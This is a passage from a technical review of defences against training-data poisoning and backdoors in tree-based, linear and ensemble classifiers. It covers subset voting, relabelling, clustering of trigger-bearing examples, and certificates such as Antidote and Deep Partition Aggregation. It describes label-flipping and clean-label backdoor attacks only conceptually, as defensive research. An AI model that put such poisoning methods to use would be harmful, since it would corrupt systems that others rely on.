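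| Spambase | 1 | 94.9 | – | 91.7 | 88.8 | 77.5 |
| Spambase | 3 | 93.4 | 1.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 83.8 |
| Spambase | 21 | 90.1 | 4.8 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1 | 69.9 | – | 68.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 3 | 68.8 | 1.1 | 68.5 | 62.3 | 58.6 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 21 | 67.6 | 2.3 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 58.3 |

Using 21 forests made accuracy on Spambase almost independent of the amount of poison, but lowered it by 4.8 points when there was none. With 10% of the labels flipped, the group of 21 was still less accurate than the single undefended forest. The group of three lost much less accuracy on clean data and was more accurate than the group of 21 at 10% and 20%, but much less accurate at 35%. The best number of forests therefore depends on the poisoning rate, which a defender rarely knows.

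Whether the defence is worth using also depends on how likely an attack is. If the only possible attack on the spam filter flips 20% of the labels, the table's figures for accuracy lost without an attack and recovered under one imply that three forests are worth using once the chance of an attack exceeds about one in three. For 21 forests, the threshold is about 69%, but it drops to about 27% if the attack flips 35% of the labels.

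The paper mainly compares each group of forests with its own accuracy on unpoisoned data. By that measure, the 21 Spambase forests lose no accuracy even when 35% of the labels are wrong. The comparison shows how stable the defended model is, but leaves out the 4.8 points of accuracy already lost by splitting the data.

The size of the training set probably explains much of the variation in the loss of clean accuracy. Each of the 21 forests trained on about 550 examples in the malware data, 140 in Spambase, 80 in Musk2 and 40 in the eye disease data. The loss was smallest for malware, where a twenty-first of the data was enough to train a good forest. The eye disease test set had only 216 images, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the losses there could be due to chance. The losses of 1.7 points on malware and 4.8 on Spambase are less likely to be due to chance.

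In the same experiments, subset voting brought no benefit when the attacker changed features instead of labels, for example by setting them to zero or to values outside their normal range. These attacks lowered a single forest's accuracy by only about 0.4 points on average, so the defence had almost nothing to recover. Increasing the number of forests from 3 to 21 lowered accuracy by a further 2.8 points on average. A defender who expected such attacks would do better without subset voting.

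Random flips are also a weak test. On Spambase, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered the undefended forest's accuracy by 3 points, whereas the chosen flips of Calzavara and colleagues lowered accuracy from 94% to 81%. The choice of labels does not explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different forests and class balances. Still, a group of 21 forests that withstands random flips may not withstand flips chosen by an attacker.

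Subset voting added little training time because the forests could train in parallel. On the malware data, three forests trained in 2.3 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for one, but they used more total processor time and considerably more memory.

### Relabelling combined with other steps

*A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) presents SecureLearn, a defence that builds on relabelling. It first gives each training example the most common label among its seven nearest neighbours, if at least 40% of them have that label. It then removes examples that lie more than three standard deviations from the average. Finally, it adds slightly altered copies of examples near the boundaries between classes, chosen with the help of the features that matter most to the model. Training on these copies is meant to make the model less sensitive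 to small changes in the data.

The first two steps can both harm genuine examples. Three votes out of seven are enough to change a label, so a handwritten 4 whose neighbours are three 9s, two 4s, a 7 and a 1 would become a 9. The outlier rule can delete unusual handwriting of a kind that the model will have to classify after training.

Paracha tested single decision trees, random forests, small neural networks and Gaussian naive Bayes, which describes each feature in each class by a bell curve and treats the features as independent. The datasets were MNIST, USPS (a smaller set of postal digits) and measurements of 150 iris flowers. One attack gave random examples wrong labels, one mislabelled the most unusual examples, and one added mislabelled copies of examples from a single class. The poisoning rates were 10%, 15% and 20%.

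The table shows the percentage recall when 20% of the labels are randomly wrong. Recall is averaged over the ten digits, so it is close to accuracy when the digits are about equally common. "Relabelling alone" is an earlier nearest-neighbour defence that Calzavara and colleagues also tested.

| Model | MNIST, relabelling alone | MNIST, SecureLearn | USPS, relabelling alone | USPS, SecureLearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
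| Random forest | 82.0 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| Decision tree | 78.3 | 77.4 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 50.5 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 77.3 |

The additional steps clearly helped the forest on USPS but made almost no difference to the single trees. Neural networks protected by SecureLearn did best, with recall of about 97% on both sets of digits. Paracha credits much of the improvement to the altered copies. For the forest on USPS, the share of its labels that were wrong fell from 26% to 9%.

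Paracha also reports that accuracy stayed at or above 90% for every model. This is hard to reconcile with naive Bayes, which had a recall of only 57% on MNIST. A likely explanation is that the thesis measures accuracy one digit at a time. Its formula counts true negatives, so an image of a 3 that the model calls an 8 still counts as correct for the other eight digits. If a is the share of images that a model labels correctly and K is the number of classes, accuracy averaged in this way is

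1 − 2(1 − a)/K.

For a = 0.57 and K = 10, this gives 91%, in line with the reported minimum. This measure differs from clean accuracy and makes every loss look smaller.

Paracha reports that the defence lowers accuracy by an average of 3%. A fall of 3 points on this measure corresponds to 15 points of ordinary accuracy with ten classes, and to 4.5 points for the iris flowers, which have three classes. The detailed results cannot show how much ordinary accuracy is lost, because the tables of recall and F1 begin at 10% poison and contain no undefended model. Paracha also describes the test set in one place as a split of the combined clean and poisoned data, so some of the scores may not come from clean test examples.

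In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, an undefended forest still classified 94% of MNIST test images correctly with 20% random flips. This is about 10 points higher than the recall of the forest protected by SecureLearn. The two experiments used different training sets and settings, so the difference does not measure how much the defence reduces performance. But it raises the possibility that the defence does more harm than random flips, at least for forests on MNIST.

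SecureLearn's advantage over other defences is also uncertain. Most of the scores reported for one rival method, which removes examples that seem to harm the model, are the same for the Iris and MNIST datasets to two decimal places. Such different datasets are unlikely to produce the same scores, so some of the figures are probably copying errors.

### Clustering suspicious groups of examples

Relabelling does not protect against clean-label backdoors, because the poisoned examples already have correct labels. Severi and colleagues developed a clustering defence against these attacks and tested it on classifiers that detect malicious network traffic and others that detect malicious Windows programs. The attacker inserts a trigger pattern into harmless examples, so that malicious traffic or programs with the same pattern may later pass as harmless.

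The defence first reduces the number of features. A decision tree trained on part of the data identifies the most informative ones, and the defender keeps the top 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and the top 16 of about 2,300 for programs. Severi and colleagues included this step because effective triggers in their setting tend to use features that strongly affect the model's decisions.

Next, an algorithm clusters the examples labelled harmless by grouping those in the same dense region of the reduced feature space. Poisoned examples tend to fall in the same cluster because they have similar trigger values. The number of clusters is not fixed in advance and exceeded 1,000 in some experiments. Examples labelled malicious do not need this check, because the attacker in this setting cannot place the trigger in them.

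The defender still has to work out which clusters contain poison. The largest is probably clean, since the attacker controls only a small share of the data. The defender trains a model on this cluster and all the malicious examples, then measures its loss on each of the other clusters. A low loss means the cluster resembles data already considered clean. The defender adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss, retrains the model and repeats the process. Poisoned clusters usually keep a high loss, because a model trained without the trigger has not learned to associate it with the harmless class.

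The simplest version stops after adding 80% of the clusters and discards the others, even when no attack has taken place. The harmless traffic that least resembles the rest is therefore always at risk of removal. Removing it gives the model fewer chances to learn that unusual traffic can be harmless, so the model may raise more false alarms. In a second version, called patching, the defender keeps the suspicious examples but replaces their most important features with values from the trusted clusters. This breaks up the trigger while preserving the other features.

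Severi and colleagues tested the defence on traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at poisoning rates of up to 5%. They measured F1 and the false positive rate (the share of harmless traffic that the model labels as malicious) on clean test data. The table gives the ranges of average results.

| Treatment of suspicious clusters | Attack success rate | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
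| Discarding | 0–6.45% | 86–97% | 0.02–0.21% |
| Patching, gradient boosting only | 0–11% | 91–95% | 0–0.08% |

Discarding suspicious clusters stopped most attacks, but F1 was as low as 86% in some settings. Patching generally gave gradient boosting a higher F1 and fewer false positives, but let slightly more attacks succeed. Even small false positive rates can produce many false alarms because harmless traffic is plentiful. In a network with a million harmless connections to check each day, a rate of 0.21% would mean 2,100 false alarms and 0.08% would mean 800. Severi and colleagues consider false alarms such a serious problem that they rule out defences with mathematical guarantees, including some forms of subset voting, for systems that check network traffic.

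Adding a poisoned cluster to the training data should make the model's loss on that cluster fall unusually sharply, so they also tried a more selective rule that marks only clusters with such a fall. For gradient boosting, this rule improved both F1 and the false positive rate, which fell by up to 0.2 percentage points when the defender discarded the marked clusters. Leaving more genuine traffic in the training set evidently helped.

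A stealthier trigger, designed to resemble normal traffic, left more poisoned examples in the supposedly clean data, but the attack was also weaker, so its success rate remained limited. This trigger caused the neural network to make mistakes even without poisoned training data, and cleaning the data cannot prevent those mistakes.

The figures for F1 and false positives come from models trained on poisoned data, as in the Timber experiments. The lack of a comparison with unpoisoned training data is less serious for backdoors, because they usually leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. An undefended model with a backdoor should score nearly as well on clean test data as one trained without poison, so the defence would account for most of any gap between the undefended and defended models. Running the defence on unpoisoned traffic would still be the best measurement, because every cluster it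 discarded would be genuine.

Severi and colleagues also tested an adapted version of selective amnesia, a defence that makes a neural network forget what it has learned by training it on random labels, then retrains it on examples known to be clean. With a clean set equal to 1% of the training data, the defence did not remove the backdoor. At 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and at 10% it fell further but did not reach zero. Experts have to check security data by hand, so even a 5% clean set could be expensive. There is also no standard way to make tree-based models forget and relearn like this.

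### Which experiments measured defence cost

The clearest measurements of how much a defence lowers clean accuracy are for subset voting with random forests. The results for relabelling and clustering mainly show how well a defended model performs after an attack.

| Study | Models | Defence | Poisoning | Evidence on defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calzavara and colleagues | Random forests | Relabelling; subset voting | Chosen label flips, up to 10% | Not measured: all defended forests learned from poisoned data |
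| *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* | Random forests | Subset voting | Random label flips and altered features, 10–35% | Measured: 0.3–1.5 points with 3 forests, 1.7–4.8 with 21 |
| Paracha | Decision trees, random forests, naive Bayes, small neural networks | Relabelling, outlier removal and altered copies | Three attacks with wrong labels, 10–20% | Reported as 3% on average, probably on a measure that understates losses |
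| Severi and colleagues | Gradient boosting, neural networks | Clustering, then discarding or patching | Clean-label backdoors, up to 5% | Indirect: network-traffic scores come from models trained on poisoned data |

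## Proofs that poisoning cannot change a decision tree's prediction

An experiment tests a classifier only against the attacks that somebody thought of trying. A certificate is a proof that no poisoning up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has tried, can change a prediction. Antidote, a tool by Drews and colleagues, produces such proofs for single decision trees. Given one input and a training set that may already be poisoned, Antidote tries to prove that the attacker's examples, whatever they were, did not change the label the tree predicts for that input.

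### What a proof guarantees

Drews and colleagues assume that an attacker has added up to n examples to the training set T. The owner doesn't know which examples these are, or whether there are any. But deleting the right ones would restore the clean training set, so the clean set must be among those that result from deleting at most n examples from T:

Δₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n}.

Let L(T)(x) be the label that input x receives from a tree trained on T. The prediction for x is robust if

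L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δₙ(T).

A robust prediction is therefore the same one that clean data would have produced. The proof doesn't depend on recognising the added examples, so it holds whether they are obvious outliers or look ordinary. However, it doesn't cover an attacker who altered or removed genuine examples, because deleting examples from the training set cannot restore the originals. Each proof also applies to only one input, so a proof for one image doesn't guarantee the prediction for another.

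### From 92 trees to a few counts

One can check robustness by retraining the tree on every set in Δₙ(T), but only when there are few such sets. The 13 numbers in the earlier example, with up to two deletions, give 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 sets. With 1,000 examples and up to 10 deletions, there are about 10²³, far too many to try.

Antidote works with counts instead. Suppose the input is 5. The test "at most 10" sends it left, where there are 7 white and 2 black numbers. Deleting two numbers never gives a different split a better score, so only the counts on the left matter. White's share is lowest when both deleted numbers are white, which leaves 5 out of 7, and highest when both are black, which leaves 7 out of 7. White has the majority in every case, so all 92 trees label the input white.

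The same reasoning applies to any leaf. Let *a* be the number of examples in the leaf with the predicted label, and *b* the number with the next most common label. If the splits above the leaf stay the same, deleting any *n* examples does not change the prediction as long as *a* − *n* > *b*. A leaf with 7 white and 2 black numbers would therefore still predict white after losing any four.

The splits do not always stay the same, and most of Antidote's work lies in keeping track of them:

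1. For every available test, it calculates a lowest and a highest impurity score that cover all possible deletions.
2. It finds the smallest of the highest scores and drops every test whose lowest score is above it. A dropped test could never have been the best one.
3. For each remaining test, it keeps the training examples on the same side as the input, and repeats the process until it reaches the chosen depth.
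4. It calculates a range for each label's share of the examples left. If one label's lowest share is above the highest share of every other label, the proof is complete.

The tool follows only the path that the input takes through the tree. When several tests survive the second step, it can merge the resulting sets of examples or keep them separate. Merging is fast but imprecise. Drews and colleagues give a case with nine numbers, one possible deletion and an input of 4, where the tests "at most 3" and "at most 4" both remain possible. The first leaves the numbers 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the second leaves 0 to 4. The merged set has to contain all nine numbers and allow for five deletions. Keeping the sets separate avoids this, but the number of sets can multiply at every level of the tree.

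### Results on handwritten ones and sevens

The largest test used the MNIST digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images. Drews and colleagues tried to prove robustness for 100 randomly chosen test images, using both the original grey pixels and a black-and-white version. They stopped any attempt after an hour. The table gives the trees' accuracy on all 2,163 test images and the average running time for black-and-white images with up to 64 poisoned examples, listing each case separately.

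| Depth of tree | Accuracy, grey pixels | Accuracy, black and white | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 97.6% | 97.4% | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | 98.3% | 97.8% | 32 seconds |
| 4 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 933 seconds |

With grey pixels and a depth of 2, Antidote proved 38 of the 100 images safe against 64 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the training set. These proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets. For one image of a 7, Antidote proved that even 192 poisoned examples could not have changed the label.

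With black-and-white pixels and trees of depth 3, the method proved that 64 poisoned examples could not change the predictions for 52 images. Merging the cases cut the average time from 32 seconds to 0.7 seconds and the memory from 1,650 to 150 megabytes, but it also reduced the number of successful proofs to 15.

Proofs are much harder with grey pixels because the learner can split each one at many brightness levels, which gives it far more tests to choose from. At depth 3, every attempt with grey pixels and separate cases ran out of time, even at a poisoning rate of 0.05% (six or seven images).

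The 38% and the 52% come from a sample of 100 images, so each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Ones and sevens are also a favourable choice, because they were among the hardest data to poison in Suya and colleagues' experiments on linear models. A tree that has to tell ten digits apart would probably yield fewer proofs.

### The price of a proof

Antidote analyses the learner without changing it, so the owner deploys the same tree with the same clean accuracy, whereas subset voting and relabelling can lower it. One drawback is computing time. At 800 seconds per image, a single processor would take about 20 days to check all 2,163 test images.

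The owner may also have to give up accuracy by choosing a shallower tree. With grey pixels, going from depth 4 to depth 2 lowers accuracy by 1.1 points, or about 24 of the 2,163 test images. On breast tumour measurements, Drews and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 91.2% at depth 1 to 94.7% at depth 4, a difference of only four of 113 cases. On mammogram data, however, accuracy peaked at 83.1% at depth 2 and fell back to 80.7% at depth 4.

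Proofs are harder for deeper trees partly because each leaf holds fewer training images. With 13,007 training images, the average leaf holds about 3,250 at depth 2 and about 810 at depth 4. The tool has to allow for all 64 poisoned images being in the leaf that the input reaches, where they would make up about 2% of the images at depth 2 and 8% at depth 4. Each extra level also adds another choice between tests with similar scores.

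The iris dataset is an exception. At depth 1, the tree had a leaf split evenly between two species, so deleting one training example could decide its label, and Antidote could prove very little. At depth 2, another test separated the two species, accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, and the predictions became more stable.

A depth of 4 is still shallow, since it allows at most 16 leaves. Antidote doesn't handle random forests, whose leaves are typically so small that one deletion can change the label.

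### Why a failed proof does not show that an attack exists

A proof can fail because the computer runs out of time or memory, in which case we learn nothing about the training data. It can also fail because the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, since interval arithmetic treats quantities as if they varied independently. In the left branch of the example, the number of whites lies between 5 and 7 and the total between 7 and 9, so division puts white's lowest share at 5/9. No training set produces that figure, because deleting two whites also reduces the total to 7. Antidote calculates this share exactly, but it still treats ranges as independent when it computes impurity scores.

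This makes the proof fail for the 13 numbers. With up to two deletions, the published rules give a range of 0 to about 5.1 for the score of "at most 10" and about 1.3 to 13.8 for the score of "at most 4". Because the ranges overlap, the tool has to keep both tests. If the tree used "at most 4", an input of 5 would go right, to four white and four black numbers, and could get either label. But the true scores never overlap, since after any two deletions the score of "at most 10" is at most about 3.1 and the score of "at most 4" is at least 4. Retraining on all 92 sets would confirm that the label is always white.

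The 62 images that Antidote could not prove safe at depth 2 may therefore include many whose predictions no attacker could change, so the 38% is a lower limit on the share of robust predictions. Even if an attacker could change each of the 62 predictions separately, they might not be able to change them all at once, because the same 64 examples would have to work for every image.

One way to narrow the gap is to search for poisoning that does change the label. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tried this in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) by altering training data at random and retraining the tree. This changed the prediction for some inputs, but for many others they could neither prove robustness nor change the prediction. Random alteration is a weak search, so a skilled attacker might succeed on some of those.

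### Flipped labels and missing examples

Meyer and colleagues also extended Antidote to cover flipped labels and genuine examples missing from the training set. Flips are harder to withstand than deletions because each flip moves a vote from the predicted label to another. If the splits stay the same, a prediction survives l flips only if a − l > b + l. The leaf with 7 white and 2 black numbers can withstand any four deletions but only two flips.

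They tested three datasets about people, using trees of depth 2 for the census data and depth 1 for the other two. For each rate of flipped labels, the table gives the percentage of test predictions that they proved could not change.

| Data | Training examples | Accuracy of tree | 0.05% flipped | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption (personality and drug use) | 1,262 | 76% | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
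| Adult (income from census records) | 32,561 | 83% | 95.8 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory |
| COMPAS (reoffending by criminal defendants) | 4,629 | 64% | 81.9 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |

Meyer and colleagues suggest that the differences come from how well the first test separates the classes. It separates them least well on COMPAS, where proofs failed in more than half of the cases even with only nine flipped labels, or 0.2%. This fits the finding of Suya and colleagues that separation between classes protects linear models.

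The tool proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct. On the drug data, the tree classified 76% of people correctly, but 94.5% of its predictions were provably stable at the lower rates. If both figures refer to the same test set, at least 18% of the predictions were provably stable and wrong.

An overall percentage can also hide large differences between groups. With 0.4% of labels flipped on COMPAS, Meyer and colleagues could prove robustness for 50.4% of White women and for no Black defendants. The random search also found more changed predictions for Black defendants, so wide ranges alone don't explain the gap.

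These rates are far below those in most label-flipping experiments. At 1%, proofs were already rare on two of the three datasets and impossible to compute on the third. At higher rates, the evidence on trees consists of measurements of damage and general theorems.

### Theorems on the noise tolerance of tree learning

Ghosh and colleagues' proof that random flips leave the best split unchanged does not apply to an attacker who picks the examples. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) considers a much stronger adversary, who sees the whole training set and replaces any share η of it with examples of their choice. Learning theorists call this nasty noise. The paper's theorem covers the standard tree-learning algorithms ID3, C4.5 and CART for two-class problems.

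It rests on an assumption about the clean data. In every region that the available tests can mark out, at least one test h must be correlated with the label y:

|Cov(h(x), y)| ≥ γ Var(y).

In other words, if the two classes in the region counted equally, a single test would predict the label correctly with probability at least ½ + γ. This assumption can fail, for example when the label depends only on whether two yes-or-no features agree and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature alone then helps predict the label, so γ is zero. An owner who has only poisoned data cannot check the assumption directly. Blanc and colleagues prove that it holds in one idealised case, where the features are independent, a small tree gives the true labels, and raising a feature never turns a positive label negative.

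Under this assumption, a sufficiently large tree has an error of at most ε on clean data, provided that η is no more than a constant times εγ. The constants in the proof are discouraging. They limit the error to

η + 12η/γ + ε.

With γ = 0.1 and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the first two terms come to about 12%. At a rate of 1%, they exceed 100%, so the limit is useless. The proof also allows the tree to have about exp(1/(4γ²ε²)) leaves. For γ = ε = 0.1, that is e²⁵⁰⁰, more than any training set could fill. The theorem shows how the tolerable amount of poison depends on the strength of the available tests, but nobody could use it to guarantee the robustness of a particular tree.

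A better proof could improve the constants but not the basic relationship. Blanc and colleagues construct a problem in which the label depends on a few features out of many. A small share of poisoned examples, in which all the relevant features point to the wrong label, cancels the correlation between each of those features and the label. The learner then can't distinguish the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, and the tree may need to grow exponentially large in the number of features before it is accurate. The required poisoning rate is roughly εγ log(1/ε), which exceeds the tolerated rate only by a logarithmic factor and constants.

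The two theorems also differ in whether they cover entropy, the impurity measure that ID3 and C4.5 use instead of Gini impurity. Ghosh and colleagues give a counterexample in which randomly flipping 40% of labels reverses the ranking of two splits under entropy, although they rarely saw this in simulations. Blanc and colleagues can include entropy because their theorem only limits the tree's error and does not require the tree to stay the same.

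That limit is an average over the whole population, so a tree could satisfy it and still mislabel the one input a targeted attacker cares about. A proof from Antidote does protect that input, but no others. Blanc and colleagues leave the extension to random forests and XGBoost as an open problem.

### Tree verification in 2025 and 2026

No newer tool for proving that poisoning cannot change an ordinary tree learner's prediction seems to have appeared by late 2026. Recent work on verifying trees has mostly dealt with other questions. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks whether a finished XGBoost model that predicts sideways ground movement follows rules from geotechnical engineering. Each basic check took less than a second, and one violation occupied a region smaller than a single step of the test grid. Verifying a finished model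 is much easier because there is only one model to check, whereas with poisoning every possible clean training set may produce a different one.

*ZKBoost* (2026) includes a procedure for certifying that a random forest was trained correctly on a given dataset. The procedure rechecks the splits and leaf labels against the data. This would expose a provider who tampered with the forest after training, but a forest trained correctly on poisoned data would pass.

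*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) comes closer to studying poisoning. The researchers computed all the nearly optimal trees for four datasets, then changed 0.25% to 6% of the examples and computed the trees again. The more examples they changed, the fewer trees appeared in both collections. But different trees can agree on most inputs, so the overlap doesn't measure how many predictions would change.

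*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) instead replaces the learner with one that is easier to reason about. Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that no single example can influence the result much, which also limits the effect of a few poisoned examples. But the owner then has to deploy a different tree, and the randomness can lower its accuracy on clean data even without an attack.

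## Guarantees for linear models, voting ensembles and small neural networks

Unlike Antidote, most methods that give guarantees for other simple classifiers require the owner to change the training, for example by filtering or splitting the data. Some limit the average error over all inputs, and others protect individual predictions.

### Filtering outliers for a linear classifier

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a defender who removes outliers and then trains a linear support vector machine on the remaining examples. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds a number of poisoned examples equal to a fraction ε of the number of clean ones.

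The defender uses two filters, both based on the centre of each class, which is the average of its examples. One removes any example too far from the centre of its labelled class. The other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two centres. To influence the model, an attacker has to find harmful examples that pass both filters.

Let L(w) be the average hinge loss of a model with weights w on the clean data. The total loss on clean and poisoned examples together, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most

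U(w) = L(w) + ε × (largest hinge loss of any example that passes the filters).

Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed U(w) for any w. Its loss on the clean examples alone cannot exceed U(w) either, because losses are never negative. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore search for the w that minimizes U(w). A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so this bound also limits the error rate.

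Suppose a spam classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and no email that passes the filters can have a loss above 2. If the attacker adds 3% poison, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, so the error rate is at most 11%. Without the filters, the attacker might add emails with a loss of 100. The limit would then be 3.05, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The limit that Suya and colleagues proved has the same two parts.

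The search for the best weights w also produces an attack. At each step, it finds the passing example with the highest loss under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. These examples make up the poison. On two image datasets, this attack raised the training loss to the calculated limit, so no attack could raise it further there.

The table gives error rates when the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data, or about 23% of the combined training set. "True centres" assumes the defender knows the class centres of the clean data. "Estimated centres" means the defender calculates them from the poisoned data.

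| Data | Clean training examples | No poison | True centres, worst attack found | True centres, guaranteed limit | Estimated centres, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 1% | up to 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 1% | up to 4% | 10% | 22% |

Text was much harder to protect. On IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23% even when the filters used the true centres, so any valid limit for these reviews must be at least 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to the label, and Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that this gives attackers many ways to build harmful examples that pass the filters. For both the reviews and the Enron emails, the calculated limits were well above the damage the attacks did, partly because the calculation allows fractions of a word, which real text cannot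 contain.

### What the filtering guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that the filters barely change the clean data. In the proof, the defender trains on every clean example and on any poison that gets through. Real filters also delete clean examples, and one setting that Steinhardt and colleagues suggest removes 30% of the data. The limit does not include any clean accuracy lost through these deletions, so the guarantee assumes that this loss is small.

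Steinhardt and colleagues also assume that the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data, and they rely on regularisation to keep it close. The assumption is easier to accept for the digits, with 13,007 images of 784 numbers each, than for Dogfish, with 1,800 images of 2,048 numbers each.

The last column of the table shows how much the guarantee depends on knowing the true centres. If the centres are estimated, the attacker can place nearly all the poison at a single point, which pulls the estimated centre of one class towards it. This turns the line between the centres, so the filter accepts poison it would have rejected before. With up to 5% poison, the digits remained fairly safe, with a loss of at most 0.12 and so an error rate of at most about 12%, but at 30% the filters failed.

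The owner of a possibly poisoned dataset cannot calculate any of these limits, because doing so requires the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the calculation for comparing defences at the design stage. Like the theorem of Blanc and colleagues, it gives a limit only on the average error.

### How many rows a vote can withstand

Training models on separate subsets of the data and having them vote can protect individual predictions from poisoning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves how much poisoned data such a vote can withstand.

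Suppose an owner splits a training set into 50 subsets, using each row's content to determine which subset it joins, and trains one model on each subset. For a new email, 35 models vote "spam" and 15 vote "legitimate". An inserted row reaches only one model, so at worst it switches one vote from "spam" to "legitimate" and narrows the lead of 20 by two. Nine inserted rows can reduce the vote to 26–24, which still gives "spam". A tenth can produce a 25–25 tie but cannot give "legitimate" a majority.

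Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the labels. If *a* models vote for the winner and *b* for the runner-up, the prediction is safe against

⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋

inserted rows, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. In the example, the certificate is 10 rows if "spam" comes first in the order and 9 if "legitimate" does. With more than two labels, the owner calculates this for each rival label and takes the smallest result.

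Deleting a row counts as one change, the same as inserting one. Altering a row counts as two changes, because the altered row may move to a different subset and so affect two models. The 35–15 vote can therefore withstand four altered rows, but a fifth could produce a tie. If the attacker can only flip labels and the owner assigns rows to subsets by their features alone, each flip affects only one model, and the vote can again withstand nine changes.

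Like a proof from Antidote, the certificate also covers poison already in the training set, because removing up to nine inserted rows could not change the result. The models can be trees, linear classifiers or neural networks, as long as the same subset always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoors. The owner counts the ensemble's votes on the input with its trigger. A large enough lead proves that the ensemble would have given the same label if it had been trained on clean data. The certificate does not help if the trigger would also fool models trained on clean data.

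### Why large certificates lower clean accuracy

Even a unanimous vote among k models can withstand at most k/2 inserted rows. If the training set has N rows, each model learns from about m = N/k of them, and the largest poisoning rate that the owner can certify is

(k/2)/N = 1/(2m).

Certifying a rate of 1% therefore requires models that learn from 50 examples each. For 5%, each model gets only 10.

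Subset voting can appear much more robust in experiments with random flips than its certificate guarantees. A group of 21 random forests on Spambase withstood 35% random flips, but 21 votes cannot certify robustness to more than 10 inserted rows, or about 0.3% of that training set. The certificate has to cover an attacker who changes a different vote with every row.

Levine and Feizi tested convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class set of German traffic signs. Their networks were larger than the ones considered here, but the results show how accuracy changes as the number of subsets grows. The last column gives how many rows can be inserted or deleted while the ensemble remains provably correct on half of the test images.

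| Data | Subsets | Examples per subset | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Rows withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 (0.75%) |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 (0.85%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 (0.02%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 (0.01%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
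| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 (0.05%) |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 (0.01%) |

On MNIST, models that were right only half the time still reached 93% accuracy by voting, because their mistakes were spread over nine wrong digits. Increasing the number of subsets from 1,200 to 3,000 lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised the certificate by 61 rows. Splitting the data further eventually reduces both accuracy and protection. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 subsets lowered accuracy by 14.5 points and also reduced the certificate, because the models had become so inaccurate that their votes scattered and the winning class led by fewer votes.

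Measuring exactly how much the defence lowers accuracy would require training the same network on the whole dataset. The small convolutional network that Lu and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 99.1% before poisoning, which suggests that the defence lowers accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points on MNIST. The defence also needs more computation. Training 3,000 networks one after another takes about 13.5 hours, at about 16 seconds each, and every prediction requires running all of them.

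A variant of the method shows that the loss of accuracy comes mainly from the shortage of examples. If the attacker can only flip labels, the owner can trust the images. Every model can then use features learned from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only from its own subset. With 1,000 subsets of CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, 1.9 points below the result for 50 subsets. The ensemble was provably correct on half of the test images after 392 flips. For the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version had a clean accuracy of 95.5%, and 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels could not change any of its correct predictions. Presumably the two digits are so easy to separate without labels that the labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

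*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit of this kind. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Subset voting would then be optimal up to a constant factor when it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. The conjecture has not been proven in general. If it holds, better guarantees will have to come mainly from learners that need less data, because better ways of splitting the data could improve only the constant factor.

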